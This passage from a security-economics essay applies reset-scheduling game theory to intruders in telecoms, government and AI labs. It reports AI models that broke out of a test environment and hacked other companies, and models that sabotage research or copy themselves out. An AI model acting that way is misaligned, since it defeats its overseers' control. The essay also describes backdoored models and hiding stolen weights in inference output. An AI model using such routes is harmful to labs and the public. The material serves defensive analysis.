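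The hackers' methods are better evidence that removing them is hard. According to the joint advisory from NSA and its partners, they changed routers' access rules to admit their own addresses, opened extra ways in, added login keys and built hidden tunnels. They also moved between companies' networks through trusted connections, so a carrier that cleaned its own equipment could still be exposed through a partner. A carrier also can't easily disconnect from the outside world for several days, because its business is connecting people.

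If each reset in the running example has only a 50% chance of removing the intruder, an intruder who enters at a random moment stays for 30 days on average under a 20-day schedule, instead of 10. To make attacks unprofitable, the defender then has to reset more often than once every 6.7 days. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes that each reset succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the defender overlooks the same tunnel every time, more frequent resets won't remove it.

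The agencies add that the hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws, and that nobody had seen them use a zero-day exploit. This suggests that k1 may be low even for a government team, though prompt patching would raise it.

### An expulsion that missed a second intruder

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) used to keep the files on people who applied for security clearances. According to *The OPM Data Breach*, a 2016 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, the agency learned in March 2014 that it had an intruder. Staff watched the intruder for about two months. After it came close to the clearance files, they expelled it on May 27 in an operation they called the "Big Bang".

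A second intruder had entered on May 7, 2014, with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor, which OPM missed during the Big Bang expulsion. Over the summer, the intruder copied background files on 21.5 million people. OPM discovered the intrusion only in April 2015, almost eleven months after the expulsion.

The earlier calculation about watching before evicting assumed that any second foothold already existed when the watching began, so each day without signs of one made its existence less likely. At OPM, the second intruder arrived about seven weeks after the watching started. Watching longer may reveal more existing footholds, but it also gives intruders more time to create new ones.

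### Backdoors on equipment that nobody rebuilds

A reset can also fail because it covers the wrong machines. Intruders often install the BRICKSTORM backdoor on network appliances, which can't run the usual security software and which security teams often don't monitor. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders edited startup files so that the backdoor would run again after every reboot. They typically used one infected appliance and kept two or more others in reserve.

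In at least two cases, the intruders used the server that manages a company's virtual machines to copy machines that held its passwords. They never turned the copies on, so the security software on them never ran. Rebuilding the company's Windows computers would have left the backdoor in place, and the intruders might still have had working passwords for the rebuilt machines.

After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a new version of their backdoor that would stay silent until a date months later. A security team that relaxed after a few quiet weeks would have missed it. In several other cases the intruders had deleted the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. Restoring a machine from such a backup could bring the backdoor back.

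Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that BRICKSTORM "routinely survives standard remediation efforts and system reboots", but doesn't give the success rate that the models need to calculate how much of an intruder's access survives a reset. Kutscher also reports that ransomware groups have exploited badly configured certificate services to create administrator accounts that password rotation doesn't affect.

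Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists, so even a perfect rebuild with every available update can still contain the flaw that first let the attacker in.

### How automation makes resets cheaper

Software replaced Microsoft's enterprise signing keys, but people had to replace its consumer keys, so resetting the two sets took different amounts of effort. Windows has also long automated password resets for computers on a company network. By default, each computer changes its own password every 30 days.

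Website certificates are now moving the same way. A certificate links a site's name to a cryptographic key until a set expiry date. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of public certificates in stages. The table also shows how long, on average, a certificate stolen at a random moment would remain valid, and how many renewals each site needs.

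| Start of limit | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after theft | Renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days | 0.9 |
| March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days | 1.8 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days | 3.7 |
| March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days | 7.8 |

If each renewal took an hour, a company with 1,000 certificates would have spent about 900 hours a year renewing them under the old limit. Under the 47-day limit it would spend almost 7,800, so most companies will have to automate renewals. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates automatically, already offers some that last only about six days.

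If automation cut the cost of a reset in the running example from 2 days of control to an hour, the defender's benefit in the fixed-interval equilibrium would rise from 0.8 to 0.996, but the defender would still reset every 20 days. The certificate industry, by contrast, is shortening its intervals as automation spreads, probably because the labour of manual renewal, rather than any estimate of the attacker's costs, had kept the old lifetimes long.

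A site that renews its certificate must also change the private key to lock out someone who stole it, but the rules don't require a new key at each renewal. Automating renewal also makes the renewal system a target.

The benefit of shorter lifetimes will be hard to measure because the limits change for every public website on the same dates, so no group will stay on the old schedule for comparison. Microsoft ran two schedules side by side, but one stolen key is too little evidence to compare them.

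## The cost of evicting an intruder from an AI lab

No published game-theoretic model appears to cover a hidden intruder in an AI lab and a defender who schedules resets. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, come closest, but they study attackers who search for inputs, such as malicious prompts, that make an AI system misbehave. In their model, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws quickly and on repairing them quickly after an attack. The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. If the defender finds a flaw first, the attacker gets nothing. Otherwise, the attacker profits until the flaw is repaired.

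Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker gives up if the defender's average time to find a flaw, multiplied by its average time to repair one, is small enough. Suppose the effort needed to find a flaw in 30 days on average is worth as much to the attacker as 10 days of control. The product then has to be at most 300, so a defender who takes an average of 30 days to find a flaw must repair it in an average of 10 days or less. If the repair speed is fixed, driving the attacker out is worth the money only when the required rate of discovery costs no more than half the expected loss from one successful attack. Each contest in the model ends with the repair, so the model doesn't cover intruders who come back.

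*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with theft from an AI developer and calls its problem a "security game". But it uses the term in the cryptographic sense, to mean an exact statement of what a thief can do, not a contest over when to act. Applying FlipIt to a lab therefore takes some guesswork, and the prices below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

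### What a lab would reset

A lab has several kinds of resource, and each needs a different reset.

| Resource | What a reset involves | Main cost | What an intruder may keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts | New passwords, keys and login sessions | Staff time | A helper on the staff |
| Build systems, which turn source code into running programs | Rebuilt servers, and programs recompiled from checked code | Delayed research | Changes hidden in the source code |
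| Computing clusters | Reinstalled software on every machine | Idle chips | Altered firmware, or a poisoned AI model |
| Storage for model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training | New encryption keys and rebuilt servers | Brief loss of access | Every copy already taken |

If 3,000 employees each lose an hour to new passwords, at $200 an hour, the reset costs $0.6 million. If 500 engineers wait a day for a rebuilt build system, it costs $0.8 million. Either is less than the $1 million that a day of control is worth in the running example.

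These costs apply only if the lab knows everything it has to reset. A speaker from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works on AI security, said in the 2025 talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops. Resetting the storage servers would miss those copies.

A poisoned AI model is a foothold that the earlier games don't include. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warn that attackers might tamper with training data so that the finished model collects or sends out research secrets when triggered. A lab could rebuild every server in the cluster and then restore the foothold by loading the same weights. To be sure of removing it, the lab might have to retrain the model. A leading model with private weights costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety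 Report 2026*.

### What an attack costs

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level (SL) that should stop each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
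| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state teams, in most standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The $10 million budget in the fourth row matches the attack cost in the running example, which makes k1 equal to 10 days. The other budgets can't sensibly be converted this way. A $1 billion operation would give a k1 of 1,000 days, which would imply that a lab could keep out the world's best spies by resetting only once every five and a half years.

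Setting k1 from an attacker's budget is a mistake, because the budget is the most the attacker can spend and k1 depends on the least it has to spend. By RAND's definition, each class of attacker can do everything the weaker classes can. If a criminal group can break into a lab for $1 million, so can a state, and k1 is then one day for both. The lab would have to reset every 2 days instead of every 20. In the game, a higher security level helps mainly by closing off the cheap ways in.

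RAND also expects a state's later attacks to cost far less than its first. Its example is a browser flaw that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state can use it in many operations, but each use risks exposing it. If that risk is 10%, each use costs about $50,000 on average.

Nobody can yet check a lab's security level against an agreed standard. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a first draft of NIST's guidance in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The agenda for a workshop at NIST that month (NIST, 2026) listed talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, an SL5 standard and a government framework.

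### The most a lab should pay for a reset

If an attacker knows only the reset rate, driving the attacker out is the better plan as long as a reset costs less than k1/0.536. If k1 is 10 days of control, that limit is 18.7 days, or $18.7 million. Against a last-move attacker who faces purely random resets, the limit is 0.854 × k1, or about $8.5 million.

Resets costing $18.7 million every 20 days would use up 93% of the value they protect, leaving the lab only as well off as if it shared control with the intruder. The table shows what a lab can pay if it wants to keep more of that value.

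| Value the lab keeps after paying for resets | Highest reset cost, attacker knows only the rate | Highest reset cost, last-move attacker and random resets |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 90% | $2 million | $1 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 15% | $17 million | $8.5 million (the limit) |
| 7% | $18.7 million (the limit) | Better to share control |

The second limit is higher if there is a minimum wait between random resets. With the 18-day schedule that van Dijk and colleagues found, the lab would keep about half the value of control, instead of 15%, when a reset costs $8.5 million. Resets would stay worthwhile until they cost roughly $16 million each.

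Halving the cost of an attack, or doubling what the attacker gains from each day of control, halves both limits, to $9.3 million and $4.3 million. If control becomes twice as valuable to both sides, the limits stay the same, but the defender has to reset twice as often. When the two sides value control equally, the first limit is 1.87 times the cost of an attack and the second is 0.854 times.

A k1 of 10 days is probably too high for today's labs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public commitment. If an attack costs just over $1 million, the limits fall to about $1.9 million and $0.9 million. The running example's $2 million reset would exceed both, so it would not be worth using to drive anyone out.

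### Stopping a cluster

The largest reset on the list is a full stop of the computing cluster. Suppose a lab trains its models on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, which are round numbers chosen for illustration. A stop would then cost $4.8 million a day, or $14.4 million for three days and $24 million for five.

A lab that pays $4.8 million a day for chips must think that control of them is worth at least that much, so $1 million a day is too low a value for this resource. Losses are simpler to count in days, because a three-day stop loses three days of use whatever the cluster's size. If an attack costs the intruder as much as 10 days of control is worth, a three-day stop every 20 days loses the lab 15% of the cluster's value, and a five-day stop loses 25%. Both figures double if the lab resets at purely random times against a last-move attacker.

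Even this is optimistic if the cluster is worth as much to the intruder as to the lab. The intruder would then recover the $10 million cost of an attack after only about two days of control, and the lab would have to stop for three days out of every four.

A rolling rebuild costs much less. If each machine is out of use for two hours while software reinstalls everything on it, the idle time costs $0.4 million for the whole cluster. Training has to continue on spare machines meanwhile. However, an intruder on a machine that hasn't been rebuilt yet can retake those that have, so a rolling rebuild works well only if the lab also restricts connections between machines.

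OpenAI has shown that a leading lab can pause training for days. In July 2026, its AI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that. OpenAI paused frontier training again from September 20 to October 1, after a model gained access to the internet. These pauses are weak evidence of what an eviction would cost, because OpenAI was containing its own models. Pausing a cluster also leaves its software unchanged, whereas an eviction has to replace it.

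The lab has also accepted large continuing costs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes significant costs and delays to research from tighter security requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* puts the compute cost of one measure, safety monitoring, at 20%, which is roughly the computing lost by stopping the cluster for three or four days in every 20.

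Shutting down systems to evict an intruder loses research output as well as idling chips. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's AI agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. A three-day stop that took the agents offline would therefore lose more than nine days of output per researcher, even if all the staff kept working.

### Stolen weights and limits on outbound data

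No reset can recover a finished file once a thief has a copy, and model weights are the clearest example. Resets protect what the lab has yet to produce: the next model, the results of current experiments and future use of the cluster. They partly protect a model still in training, because a stolen early copy becomes less valuable as training improves the model.

Even finished weights lose some of their value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, so stealing a model saves less and less over training an equally good one. If the weights lose value at that rate, monthly resets would reduce the thief's gain in the earlier three-stage theft from 78% of the original value to 49%. These figures count only the money saved, and a model that can help someone build a weapon remains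 just as dangerous when it becomes cheaper to train.

Resets do more against the theft itself if copying the weights takes a long time, and their size slows the copying. IAPS points out that they run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation. A lab can slow copying further by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. At SL4, RAND calls for limits built into the hardware, so that an intruder who controls the software can't lift them. For a 2-terabyte model, the limits would work out as follows.

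| Limit on outbound data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

With the loosest limit, a thief can copy the whole file in an afternoon, so resets every 20 days hardly matter. The tightest limit forces the thief to break in at least ten times, even if it returns immediately after every reset. If each break-in costs $10 million, this raises the cost of the theft from $10 million to at least $100 million and gives the defender at least ten chances to discover it.

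Developers' security staff have helped work out how strict such limits should be. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, thank security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. Their draft puts model weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no connection to the outside world. A physical limit on each enclave's outbound data should prevent theft even if every other defence fails. People have to carry larger transfers by hand on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

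A limit on outgoing data is harder to apply to a model that serves the public, because answering customers' requests means sending out a lot of data every day. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* considers a thief who fully controls the server that runs the model and can hide stolen data in its answers. If a service sends out 4 terabytes of text a day and the thief can hide data in 1% of it, the thief gets 40 gigabytes a day and has all 2 terabytes of the model's weights in 50 days. The server's work is predictable, since it consists of matrix multiplications and text, so the defender can use a second system to check whether the answers are what the model should have produced.

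The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limits on output. Some thought the limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. The disagreement may matter less for labs close to automating AI research, which are the labs Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider. Such a lab would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, and could keep that model's outbound traffic small. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes buildings with one-way data links for running finished models at SL5. The software in these buildings would stay fixed, which would make it easier to restore to a known clean state but harder to patch.

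None of this protects research ideas, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can leak in a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. They recommend dividing research into compartments so that few people know all of it. FlipIt gives a way to estimate the benefit. If a lab splits its work into ten equal compartments and each requires a separate $10 million attack, taking over one compartment gains the attacker a tenth as much per day, and k1 rises from 10 days to 100. If resetting one compartment also costs a tenth as much as resetting everything, the lab can reset each compartment every 200 days instead of every 20. But researchers then learn less from each other, and at the two highest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on travel and communication that would change how a lab works.

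### Break-ins at AI companies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, as irreversibly leaked by 2024, and gives models from Meta and Mistral as examples.

The absence of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they know of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other breaches at AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. The Hugging Face case is unusual because the intruders were AI agents, which also hacked four other services that OpenAI didn't name.

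Insiders have caused some of the best-documented losses. Scheduled resets would not have stopped the former Google engineer described in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), who was convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. The secrets included chip designs and software for training advanced models.

Giving fewer people access to the weights would help. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is 63% with 1,000 people and 3% with 30.

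An AI model can also be an insider. Thiergart and colleagues include models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, and expect the defences against spies to work against much of this behaviour. Like a human insider, such a model keeps its access after a reset if the lab gives it the new passwords.

### How AI changes both costs

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers using AI tools had become faster and had lower operating costs. AI can also make resets cheaper for defenders by automating patches and rebuilds. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon.

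If a lab can commit to its reset schedule, the benefit depends only on the ratio of the reset cost to the attack cost, but the number of resets depends on the attack cost itself.

| Change from the running example | k0 (days) | k1 (days) | Days between resets | Lab's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Both costs fall tenfold | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Attacks fall tenfold, resets by half | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
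| Resets fall tenfold, attacks by half | 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 0.98 |

If both costs fall equally, the lab is no worse off, but it has to reset every two days, which is practical only if resets need almost no human work. The third row seems more likely for clusters. Automation removes the labour from a rebuild, but the chips still sit idle while it runs, and as AI agents do more of the research, each idle hour loses more of it. The last row is plausible for passwords and keys, where labour is most of the cost.

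*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on defensive AI. In its game, both sides invest in AI, and the attacker's investment makes the defender's less effective. The more AI the defender has deployed, the more the attacker gains by undermining it, so spending on defence encourages spending on attack. The system that resets the lab's machines is an obvious target because it needs permission to change all of them.

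### Can a lab price out a state?

RAND's experts disagreed about how well security measures could protect a lab more than about almost anything else. Some thought the SL3 measures would secure a lab against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029.

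A lab may be able to make stealing a model too expensive even for a state, because the theft is worth no more than the cost of the cheapest other way to get an equally good model, such as training one or waiting for somebody to publish one. States also have other uses for their best teams. RAND says that even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations, so most labs would face a standard operation with a limited budget.

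The counterargument is that another attempt may cost the state very little. The table gives the cost of the three-stage theft described earlier, in which the intruder must finish all three stages between two resets.

| Days between resets | Average number of attempts | Total cost at $10 million each | At $1 million each | At $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5 | $125 million | $12.5 million | $1.25 million |
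| 15 | 70 | $700 million | $70 million | $7 million |
| 7 | 560 | $5.6 billion | $560 million | $56 million |

If the weights are worth $500 million to a state and each attempt costs $10 million, resets every 15 days make the theft unprofitable. If each attempt costs $1 million, the resets have to be weekly, and at $100,000 even weekly resets are far too infrequent. RAND thinks a state's cost per attempt is much lower than the full cost of an attack, so I would not rely on resets to make a top-priority theft unprofitable.

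Slowing a state down is more realistic, because the delay doesn't depend on what an attempt costs. With weekly resets, one team needs almost 11 years on average, whether it pays $10 million per attempt or $100,000. But a state can send ten teams working independently, and one of them would succeed in about a year on average, or sooner if any of them keeps a foothold.
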